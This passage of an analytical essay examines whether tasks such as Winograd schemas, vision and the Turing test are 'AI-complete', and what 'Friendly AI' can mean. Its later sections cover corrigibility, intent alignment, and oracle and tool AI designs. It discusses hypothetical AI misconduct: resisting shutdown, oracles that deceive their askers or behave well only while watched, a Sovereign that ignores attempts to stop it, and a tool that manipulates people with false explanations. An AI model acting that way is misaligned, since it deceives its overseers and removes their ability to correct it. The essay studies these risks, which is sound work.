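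Two of the survey's authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the test, which makes their verdict on it more credible. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving Winograd schemas does not show that a system has common sense, let alone intelligence. They give several reasons:

- Word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences that researchers usually test. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs but not trees.
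- Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that scores dropped significantly when they used stricter scoring and corrected for leftover clues and for knowledge that had leaked in from the training data.
- Models that picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for their choice.

Some researchers had predicted this. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever techniques for the test without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the test. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

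The survey also lists failures of common sense elsewhere, such as nonsensical answers from language models and robots with very little understanding of their surroundings. The list describes the systems of 2022, so it isn't evidence about the models of 2026. But it does show that machines still lacked reliable common sense two years after they nearly matched people on Winograd schemas.

### Computer vision

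The Jargon File's entry *AI-complete* gives two examples of AI-complete problems, one of which is building a system that sees as well as a human. Machines reached human level on one narrow test of vision in 2015. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network failed on 4.94% of photographs in ImageNet, a test that allows five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belongs to. The estimated failure rate for a person was 5.1%.

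A network that can label a photograph of a kitchen may still be unable to tell whether the kettle is about to fall off the counter. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a broader test than labelling, visual question answering, in which a system answers free-form questions about pictures. Its dataset contained about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the new field, called visual question answering "a truly AI-complete task" because it requires knowledge from more than one area.

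The label had therefore moved from seeing in general to a particular task still unsolved. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) warned that even this task might have solutions that did not require "true AI", and described a plan to add new questions whenever some types became too easy. Shapiro had noticed the same pattern in AI as a whole. People considered James Slagle's program, the first to solve calculus problems at the level of first-year students, to be AI, but many stopped calling such programs AI once they were on sale.

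Moving the label is sometimes fair. The Jargon File described the vision problem as building a machine that sees as well as a human, and sorting photographs is only a small part of that. But if people always apply the label to whatever remains unsolved, no achievement can count as evidence against it.

### The Turing test

The Turing test is the only one of these tasks with a proposed proof of AI-completeness, and that proof, by Yampolskiy, works only if passing means giving the right answers. For decades, no program came close to passing. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recounts that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest with expert judges, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize.

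Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version of the test. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. Some models received only background information and a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and knows little about the world.

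The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human. If they could not tell the difference, the figure would be about 50%.

| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
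| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona seemed human significantly more often than the actual humans did. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators were not simply guessing. Jones and Bergen did not try longer conversations or recruit expert interrogators, so their result does not show that GPT-4.5 would have won the Loebner Prize.

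The result also doesn't show that GPT-4.5 had the full range of human abilities. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Few interrogators judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, but those who did were among the most likely to be right. The persona may therefore have helped partly by making the model seem less knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, not how intelligent it is.

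They do not think that the models won through tricks alone, because a model had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. This argument is not conclusive. Interrogators most often explained their choices by the witness's writing style, and if style decides a game, a model with the right style can beat a real person who writes more formally.

### One method for many tasks

The best evidence for the prediction is that a single kind of system eventually learned all of these tasks. Chess programs could only play chess, whereas one large language model can translate a letter, work out what a pronoun refers to, answer questions about a photograph and hold a conversation. Its builders gave it these abilities by training a large network on an enormous amount of text and images, which helped with all of the tasks, and not by converting one task into another. This fits Chow's proposal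 to define AI-complete problems by the methods that solve them rather than by reductions.

Statistics on test scores support the same conclusion. Factor analysis finds a few underlying quantities that explain why many scores rise and fall together. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, applied it to more than a thousand models and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the results better than one.

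A large common factor is weaker evidence for equivalence than it may seem. Among children aged six to sixteen, scores in arithmetic and reading would rise together because older children are better at both, but teaching a child to read does not teach them long division. Language models similarly differ greatly in size and amount of training, and both affect almost every score.

### High scores on one test and almost none on another

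Two tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, show how far apart a single model's scores can be. In ARC-AGI-1, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The system gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the same model scored 0.37%, the highest score the foundation reported for any leading model.

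Later models closed most of this gap within six months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models from different companies (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It scored 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working context.

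The low score in March is evidence against strict equivalence, because a model that scored almost perfectly on one set of puzzles had very little ability on another set that people find manageable. But the rapid improvement suggests that the two tests have a lot in common, since the companies did not need decades of separate research for the second one. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% shows that a score depends partly on the software around the model, just as GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test depended on its persona.

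### What the label can mean

Calling a set of tasks AI-complete might mean that they are strictly inter-reducible, so that a solver for one would give a solver for the others with little extra work. The record counts against this. Machines matched people at labelling photographs in 2015 and at translating news from Chinese in 2018, nearly matched them on Winograd schemas in 2019, and passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025. At each stage, engineers had a working system for one task and still needed years of further work for the next. A defender can reply that these tests contain only a sample of each task, and that nobody had really solved any of the tasks. In that case the record doesn't refute the claim, but none of these successes can support it either.

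A weaker claim is that the tasks' difficulty is correlated because they depend on many of the same things, such as broad knowledge and large amounts of computing power, so progress on one usually comes with progress on the others. The record supports this fairly well. Fifty-five years passed between Bar-Hillel's paper and the ImageNet result, and then machines reached or approached human level on tests of all four tasks within about ten years. But a system that is good at one task may not be good at another, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores show.

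The label can also mean only that nobody knows how to do the task without first building general intelligence. This was a fair description of vision and language when the Jargon File entry appeared in 1991. But it depends on what researchers know at the time, so it can quickly stop being true. In 2018 the best program did little better than chance on Winograd schemas, and by the end of 2019 a language model that could not hold a conversation was getting nine out of ten right.

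## What "Friendly AI" can mean

Like AI-completeness, FAI-completeness depends partly on what researchers know how to build. It also depends on what they want to build, because people have used the name "Friendly AI" for quite different machines. Researchers have to choose one of these machines before they can say which problems are equivalent to building it.

In *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, ChrisHallquist (2012) questioned how a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the term. The paper's definition of Friendly AI requires a stable and desirable utility function, which is roughly a score for outcomes that the AI tries to make as high as possible. A Nanny AI could have such a function, but the paper seemed to treat Nanny AI as something other than Friendly AI. In the comments, Kaj Sotala collected earlier uses of the term. Yudkowsky had mostly used it for any advanced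 AI that benefits people, while critics such as Ben Goertzel used it for Yudkowsky's approach to designing one.

The targets below run roughly from the least demanding to the most, although some of them differ in kind more than in degree.

### One powerful task without a catastrophe

Yudkowsky set a very low bar for safety in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He would accept an AI that carries out one "pivotal" task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A pivotal task is one that stops anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example, which he does not recommend, is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He says he is not asking for an AI that matches human values exactly or gives satisfying answers to moral dilemmas. The bar for ability is much higher, since no weak system could carry out such a task.

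Arbital, an online reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the alignment articles, describes a type of AI that might meet this standard. Its article *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. The opposite is a "Sovereign", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. A task-directed AI can ask its users what they meant, and its builders can keep it no more powerful than its tasks require. It also needs to know less about what people want. Explaining "cure cancer" to an AI so that it doesn't kill the patients is difficult, but probably easier than explaining everything people value.

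The standard example in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* is an AI that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It should not paint everything else pink as well, just in case some of it counts as a car, or run over anyone standing in the way. Several alignment subproblems come up at once:

- **Conservatism:** the AI stays close to the examples it has seen. After seeing 20 burritos it makes a very similar one, even if nobody thought to show it a poisonous burrito and label it as bad.
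- **Low impact:** the AI avoids all large side effects, because "large" may be easier to define than "bad".
- **Mild optimisation:** the AI stops once it has done the job reasonably well.
- **Safe abort:** a stop button halts the AI and also any machines it has built.

None of these requires a complete account of human values, but none is enough on its own. For example, an AI whose only goal was low impact might alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the pink cars.

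### Trying to do what the operator wants

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, a property now often called intent alignment. This definition concerns only the AI's motives. If the AI buys apples because it believes the operator likes apples, it is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Learning about that preference would make the AI a better assistant without making it more aligned.

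Intent alignment does not guarantee the previous target. An AI with good motives can still make a terrible mistake, and one of Christiano's examples is an aligned AI accidentally building an unaligned one. He argues that intent alignment is still the urgent part of the problem. Rohin Shah, another researcher, agreed that an AI trying to help seems much less likely to cause human extinction, even if it makes errors. Christiano concedes that his definition is very imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and what it means for a person to want something.

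### Accepting correction

An AI is corrigible if it accepts and supports correction or shutdown by its operators. This is hard to combine with pursuing a goal, because a robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so after someone switches it off, and almost any goal gives an AI a similar reason to resist shutdown. Yudkowsky reports that researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that would let its operators switch it off but would not try to make them do so. He compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to make an exception and answer 555 for 222 + 222. The exception might hold during training, but he expects it to fail on unfamiliar problems.

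Corrigibility differs in kind from the other targets because it describes how an AI responds to its operators, but not what else it does. For example, a machine that did nothing except switch off on request would be perfectly corrigible but useless.

### Holding the whole of human values

Full-coverage Friendly AI demands much more than task-directed AI. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a perfect Friendly AI that does the right thing even if one programmer is wrong about what that is, and a "truly perfect" one that does so even if all of them are. It presents these as ideals to think about before making any compromises. But it also firmly requires that a solution not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because Yudkowsky thought such solutions would eventually fail. This requirement rules out limiting the AI's power, which is one of the main advantages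 of the task-directed approach.

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described what such an AI should aim for. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky defines Fred's volition as what he would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. It acts where these extrapolated wishes agree, and it needs stronger agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. If the wishes are too unpredictable, a young Friendly AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

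CEV therefore requires more than the values people have today. It also requires an AI with other abilities that are difficult to achieve. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, developers might need to build an AI that learns goals, then teach it to do what people know they mean, and only then tell it to carry out CEV.

Even in 2004, Yudkowsky did not think that the parts of this project were equally hard. He listed three of them:

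- keeping a well-specified goal stable while the AI modifies itself, which he called relatively straightforward in theory
- choosing something nice for the AI to do, which he placed in the middle
- designing a framework for goals that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity, which he called the hard part

He added that people spend too much time on what the AI should want because this is the easiest part to argue about. This ranking conflicts with the claim that all AI safety problems are similarly difficult.

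### Solving philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in these debates, set the most demanding target. He argued that making superintelligent AI safe amounts to solving philosophy, or at least metaphilosophy, the study of how people solve philosophical problems. Builders of a Friendly AI seem to need answers about consciousness, decision theory and the foundations of mathematics. He thought control was not enough, because a human with perfect control of an AI could still do terrible things with it. He therefore doubted that anyone could reach safety by gradually improving the controls on early systems.

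One reply was that modest AIs could do much of the work under restraint, for instance by predicting what human philosophers would conclude. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times faster, should need less than a month. Wei Dai answered that an AI that could predict philosophical judgements using general intelligence alone would probably already be superintelligent in many other fields, and therefore dangerous. The disagreement depends on whether philosophical ability comes later than other abilities, which neither side could show.

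Wei Dai also objected to treating intent alignment as the main problem. An AI that sincerely tries to help could still corrupt its operators' values, for example by giving them power faster than their moral thinking can adapt or by presenting arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Christiano agreed that such problems matter but preferred to keep them separate. One of his examples was an AI that gives in to a threat to blow up the world, although its operators would later decide that giving in was wrong. Christiano did not count this as an alignment failure, because people face such decisions with or without AI. Another participant had classed every example on Christiano's list as an alignment failure. Because they disagreed about what alignment includes, solving a subproblem might be enough for Christiano's target but not for the other participant's.

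Wei Dai's argument is most convincing for an AI that will shape the long-term future without supervision. It is less convincing for an AI that does one job and stops. An AI that paints cars, for example, does not seem to need a theory of consciousness.

### Solving alignment without solving the whole future

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a definition of solving the alignment problem that asks for more than a single safe task but much less than CEV. It has four conditions:

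- **Safety:** people avoid a loss of control, in which AIs that have gone rogue become the dominant actors on the planet.
- **Benefits:** people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases.
- **Creation:** they build superintelligent AI agents.
- **Elicitation:** they become able to use these agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

Carlsmith has separate names for other ways of escaping disaster. People have "avoided" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and "handled" it if they build them but can use them safely only for a limited set of tasks, such as research in mathematics. In either case, they might still get the main benefits by other means, such as less capable AIs that run very fast.

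He then sets aside five stricter standards. Safety at all scales would mean being able to continue safely to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, and fully competitive safety would mean doing so while keeping up with even extremely reckless rivals. Permanent safety would rule out a loss of control forever, and near-term safety for perhaps a few decades. Complete alignment, which is close to full-coverage Friendly AI, would require AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection.

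Carlsmith doubts that complete alignment is necessary for the main benefits. The argument that it is necessary assumes that nobody could limit what a superintelligence does or correct it afterwards, and that any error in its goals would ruin the future. He doesn't take these assumptions for granted. His definition is still hard to meet, because some of the AIs must be willing to help make the next generation safe. But someone who met it could then use safe, superintelligent help to work on the stricter standards. On this view, full-coverage Friendly AI is a later, optional project.

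### The broad reading and the utopia machine

One commenter objected that whether a problem is FAI-complete depends on what "Friendly AI" means. Getting an AI to have a decent understanding of people's intentions does seem to be FAI-complete if the term means something broad, but the claim looks very dubious if it means a machine that creates a utopia.

The first concerns the film *Bruce Almighty*, whose hero receives God's powers. The commenter has human values but understands them imperfectly. With Bruce's powers, he would trust himself to make some very large improvements to the world, but not to create a utopia in one go. If he is right about himself, a mind can be trustworthy for some good actions but not others, and a utopia machine would need to understand human values better than an ordinary person does.

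That conclusion seems right, but the example doesn't show that such a mind would be safe. People with great power have often trusted themselves too much. As the commenter admitted, Bruce also gets results just by willing them, whereas an AI has to choose how to bring them about. Many of the dangers in the pink-car example come from that choice.

A defender of FAI-completeness could reply that a mind fit to make large improvements could study its own values and gradually take on more. This may be true, but it supports only a weak kind of equivalence. In discussing Nanny AI, ChrisHallquist distinguished the claim that people who can build a Nanny AI can also build a Friendly AI from the claim that people who have built a Nanny AI have already built a Friendly AI. In his comment on the post, Muehlhauser moved from "may be FAI-complete" to "really full-blown Friendly AI" as if there were no difference.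 A mind like the commenter's might eventually help to build a utopia machine without already being one.

The other example is a superintelligence that works out the intent behind any command and carries it out, if the command comes with the right authorisation code. The person who proposed this example used it to argue against Yudkowsky's claim that a genie is safe only if it shares the values behind the wish, since this machine has nobody's values. Someone with the code might use the machine to do horrible things to humanity if they were selfish, or a great deal of good if they were truly altruistic, but it would be safe for them either way.

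Yudkowsky had considered a similar case in 2004. A genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred angrily tells it to obey, and it does. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. He was judging the genie by whether it helps Fred, and obeying him is not enough to meet that standard. Carlsmith uses a different standard. If a dictator puts an AI general in charge of an army and it invades another country as the dictator intended, Carlsmith does not count the AI as rogue. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, a later essay, proposes that AI builders aim for obedience, with an AI whose first and only motivation is to keep taking and following its principals' commands.

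The authorisation code is also a problem for the broad half of the dilemma. The machine understands intentions extremely well and acts on them, yet whether it is good for humanity depends on who has the code. So understanding intentions is not FAI-complete if "broad" Friendly AI means an AI whose effects are good for humanity. It is closer to being FAI-complete if "broad" means safe for the operator, but the AI must still be motivated to act on what it understands.

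### How the target changes the subproblems

The table compares five of these targets. A subproblem is necessary if nobody can reach the target without solving it, and sufficient if solving it would be enough.

| Target | Necessary | Not necessary | Is one subproblem sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One powerful task without catastrophe | Identifying the task and preventing disastrous side effects | Learning all human values | No |
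| Intent alignment | Making the AI try to do what its operator wants | Knowing everything the operator values | Yes, by definition |
| Corrigibility | Making the AI accept correction and shutdown | Learning all human values | Yes, by definition, but the AI may be useless |
| Carlsmith's solution | Preventing loss of control and safely eliciting the main abilities | Complete alignment | No |
| Full-coverage Friendly AI | Learning or extrapolating human values and keeping the goal stable | Accepting shutdown once the AI is finished | No |

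On Wei Dai's view, solving philosophy would also be necessary for any target that includes a safe superintelligence.

Full-coverage Friendly AI requires learning all human values, but a single task does not. A corrigible AI accepts shutdown, whereas a finished Sovereign with exactly the right goals could safely ignore anyone who tried to stop it. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky warned against confusing the plan to build such a Sovereign with the plan to build a corrigible AI. He thought both were unworkable at present, but for different reasons. Arbital's *List* of value-alignment subjects also includes a safe genie and a "Normative Sovereign" as separate research agendas.

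An AI that meets the most demanding target would not necessarily meet the others. A full-coverage Friendly AI might well refuse its operator's request to paint all the cars on Earth pink, since most owners would object. It would probably be wonderful to have, but it would not do whatever its operator wants.

Christiano proposed a link between two designs that resembles a real reduction. The first is a genie that behaves safely as long as it consults a human. The second is a "pseudo-genie" that consults the human only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the human would have said. Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie would cause no catastrophe unless it made a wrong prediction or the original genie would have caused one too. Yudkowsky (2015) answered that this seems true "so long as nothing goes wrong". For example, a person who has actually answered the last 99 questions may respond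 differently from one who has answered only the hundredth. Even if the procedure works, it assumes a safe genie and good predictions of people, both of which alignment researchers are trying to obtain.

### MIRI's move towards limited tasks

According to the LessWrong wiki, MIRI claimed that any safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete. That claim fits Yudkowsky's refusal in 2001 to rely on limits to an AI's intelligence. His view had changed by the time of his exchange with Christiano, around the end of 2015. He thought it more than 50% likely that a Sovereign would be much harder to build than a low-impact AI that takes orders. But he allowed that almost all the difficulty might lie in what the two have in common, such as getting an AI to do anything its builders specify. In that case, going on to build a Sovereign might add only 1% to the difficulty.

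MIRI's research interests moved in the same direction. In March 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-directed AI. Arbital suggested that building a task-directed AI instead of a Sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". CEV became a possible goal for a project's second AI, after a task-directed AI had removed the immediate danger. The *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* refers to changes in the organisation's view of the strategic landscape. That year MIRI described a plan in which developers would use a minimal aligned AGI to end the period of acute risk, and leave aligning fully autonomous systems for later. Wei Dai complained that MIRI had never explained why it stopped aiming directly for a Sovereign.

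This change amounts to conceding that safe and useful AI may not require full-coverage Friendly AI, and that some targets are probably easier than others. If almost all the difficulty is shared, something close to the old claim could still be right, but Yudkowsky had come to think this less likely than not. The old claim also holds if "Friendly AI" is defined more broadly. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that a design that does useful pivotal things, and never kills its operator except through a factual error, would be "a full in-principle solution to Friendly AI". If any safe and sufficiently useful design counts as Friendly AI, every such design is FAI-complete by definition, and calling a limited system FAI-complete no longer implies that it requires the whole of human values.

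Yudkowsky was still pessimistic about limited systems. In 2022 he called the corrigible approach less unworkable than CEV but "still lethally unworkable", because he expected resistance to correction to arise naturally in any sufficiently capable AI. In a 2023 note on Arbital, he wrote that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to deliberate. MIRI changed its strategy the same year and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

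## Whether a safe oracle, tool or guardian AI requires Friendly AI

Before MIRI became interested in limited tasks, its researchers argued that giving an AI a limited role would not avoid the problem of Friendly AI. They made this claim about three designs: an Oracle AI that only answers questions, a Tool AI that shows people plans without carrying them out, and a Nanny AI that guards humanity against more advanced AIs.

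Proponents of the view that a safe oracle, tool or guardian AI requires Friendly AI have made two kinds of argument. The argument from use is that anyone who had one of these limited systems could use it to get a Friendly AI. This argument fails if people cannot put the right request to the system or cannot trust its output. The argument from construction is that nobody could build the limited system safely without already knowing how to build a Friendly AI. It fails if there is an easier way to make the system safe.

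### Asking an oracle for a Friendly AI

The argument from use appears in a single sentence by Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He held that an oracle is bound to be FAI-complete if it accepts questions in ordinary English and people can ask it, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" With its unstated premises filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The oracle correctly answers any question that people can ask in English.
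2. People can ask it for the code of an AI that always does the right thing.
3. People can run the code that it gives them.
4. Therefore, anyone who has the oracle can have a Friendly AI.

LessWrong paraphrases the question as "What should I do?", which is a different question. The answer to Yudkowsky's question is a program, which would keep making good decisions even if somebody switched the oracle off, while the answer to "What should I do?" is advice to one person. That advice produces a Friendly AI directly only if the best thing the person can do is run a particular program. Otherwise the person has to keep asking and following the advice, so that the person and the oracle together act like a very slow Friendly AI.

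The two questions also require different knowledge. A wise friend can sometimes tell us what we should do but cannot write the code for a superintelligence. The word "I" also makes the paraphrase ambiguous, since a burglar who asks what he should do may want advice that serves his own aims. In 2012 Yudkowsky used a third version, "What AI should we build?", which avoids some of these problems because it is about an AI and refers to a group.

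### Oracles that accept fewer questions

The argument does not apply to an oracle that accepts only certain questions. A protein-folding oracle, for example, would take a protein's amino acid sequence and return the protein's shape, so nobody could ask it for the code of an AI. Designing a protein whose shape encodes the answer to a moral question would not help, because the designer would first have to work out the answer.

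But such an oracle may not be useful enough to matter. Arbital's *Oracle* mentions one that would tell people whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. Arbital's contributors thought people might be able to build it safely, but could not see how to use it to save the world. A defender of the argument could therefore make a narrower claim, that any oracle powerful enough to protect people from other AIs is FAI-complete. That may be true, but it needs an argument that no oracle restricted to, say, engineering or medicine would be powerful enough, which Yudkowsky's sentence doesn't provide.

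Restricting the answers works less well than restricting the questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed many ways of controlling an oracle, and a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, summarises several. One is to let the oracle reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow any attempt to manipulate the people asking. But people could still ask whether the first binary digit of the shortest suitable program is 1, then about the second digit, and so on. A one-megabyte program would take about eight million questions. The restriction makes extracting a Friendly AI from a general oracle slower, but not impossible.

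### Checking the answer

An oracle in complexity theory is correct by definition, so a reduction can use its answers without checking them. A real AI's answers may be mistaken or deceptive, so people need some reason to trust the code of a supposed Friendly AI before they run it.

For some questions, we can check an oracle's answer without relying on its honesty. If the oracle gives values that are supposed to satisfy a list of conditions, anyone can quickly check whether they do. If it gives a formal proof of a theorem, a simple program can check each step.

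Other answers are much harder to check. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, imagined an AI that recommends a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People might not even be able to verify that the protein folds as the AI claims. They could still make a small amount of the protein and test it on cells, although this would carry some risk.

People who asked an oracle for the code of an AI that always does the right thing might be unable to check it in practice. They could not judge the code by reading it without much of the theory they hoped to get from the oracle, and running it would mean switching on a superintelligence that might have bad goals and might behave well only while they were watching.

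The companion paper proposes that people ask only questions they could answer themselves given enough time, then thoroughly test perhaps a thousand of the oracle's answers, chosen at random. An oracle that was wrong 0.3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all thousand tests. The answers to test must be chosen after the oracle has given them, because an oracle that could guess which questions were tests might answer those differently.

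Sampling is less helpful for Yudkowsky's question. People ask the oracle that question because they cannot answer it themselves, so it is not among the questions they sampled. An oracle could also answer every ordinary question correctly and give a false answer only to the question that would let it shape the future. The paper also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would go unnoticed only if they all happened to tell the same one. But many different programs might be Friendly AIs, so honest oracles could disagree too.

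People might instead trust an answer because they understand how the system produces it. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did not know which moves it would make but knew exactly how it found them. He doubted that anyone could yet write a program that "knowably" solves philosophical problems in the same way. If people can trust the code an oracle writes for a Friendly AI only if they understand how the oracle reasons about right and wrong, the argument from use depends on the argument from construction. Without that understanding, the oracle's owners might have the correct code but no good reason to run it.

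### Whether an oracle needs goals

People who propose an Oracle AI often say that it would not need goals, because it would only answer questions. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky replied that this mistakes how much work an answer takes. When someone asks the time and we say "7:30", we do not notice having a goal, but we have used a brain that evolution shaped over a very long time and a watch that someone carefully designed. A superintelligent oracle would have to decide what to learn, how to search for answers and how to improve its own code. His argument from construction can be set out like this:

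1. A superintelligent oracle must pursue the goal of answering questions, and must be very good at achieving it.
2. A superintelligence that pursues a goal without sharing human values is likely to do so in harmful ways.
3. Therefore, a safe oracle must share human values, which makes it a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an oracle whose goal is to answer as many questions as possible, which might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* adds that an oracle might convert all the matter around it into computers to answer one question more accurately.

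An obvious remedy is to give the oracle a second goal, to affect the world only through its answers. Yudkowsky considered a version with an infinite penalty for any other effect. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything near it, so every action incurs the infinite penalty, and the penalty gives the oracle no reason to prefer one action to another. This refutes only a crude version of the idea, as Yudkowsky admitted, and later researchers have worked on more careful definitions of low impact.

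His stated conclusion is weaker than the argument's. He wrote that getting an oracle to answer questions as its programmers meant them is "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem", and that he was not saying nobody could build one. A big problem can belong to the theory of Friendly AI without being equivalent to the whole of it. In a comment on the essay he went further and said the design should really be called "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would not skip any of the theoretical work or the AI's understanding of "should".

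The companion paper to *Thinking Inside the Box* disputes that last point. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they would all want a safe oracle to stay in its box and answer questions accurately. The paper therefore calls a safe oracle "strictly" easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. It suggests that the autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder, judging by the information needed to describe all those values.

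This is a good argument that builders of an oracle have less to specify, but it doesn't show how much easier their whole task would be. A phrase such as "stay in the box" is short because people already know what it means, but the same paper explains that the builders would have to define space, time and the AI's own identity. For example, they would have to decide whether a slightly modified copy of the oracle's code running elsewhere counts as the oracle leaving its box. If most of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to follow any specification at all, a shorter specification saves little work.

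### Karnofsky's Tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long criticism of the organization now called MIRI. He objected that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

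Karnofsky distinguished a tool from the usual idea of an oracle, which he described as either an unfriendly AI trapped in a box or an AI carefully designed to have the goal of being helpful. A tool would have no goals, so it would have no reason to trick anyone. He also thought tools would let people learn from experience. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if a hundred experts checked the design of a supposedly Friendly agent and then released it. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

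LessWrong gives an argument from construction against this proposal:

1. A powerful tool must make extremely complex decisions, such as how many resources to use and how to present its answers so that people understand them.
2. It could make many of these decisions in catastrophic ways.
3. Therefore, a safe tool is FAI-complete.

The conclusion also requires the premise that only an AI with human values would avoid the catastrophic choices. Builders might be able to make some of these choices in advance, for example by giving the tool a fixed amount of computing time and no way to get more.

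Karnofsky had sketched his tool AI as a short program. In his reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knew how to write four of its parts: those for understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, searching for good plans and explaining the chosen plan.

Searching for good plans would require a great deal of ability, because a general planner could not examine every possible plan. Even Google Maps does not examine every possible route. Yudkowsky compared the search to solving a Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a method that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing new algorithms. A tool that produces better plans than people do would also have to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it less like Google Maps.

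The explanation raises a different problem, because the tool has to choose among many possible explanations. Yudkowsky discussed three standards it might use:

- **Accuracy:** a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction true at no cost.
- **Good outcomes:** the tool may say false things because believing them would lead people to do what it calculates is best.
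- **Happiness:** the tool may try to persuade people to take drugs.

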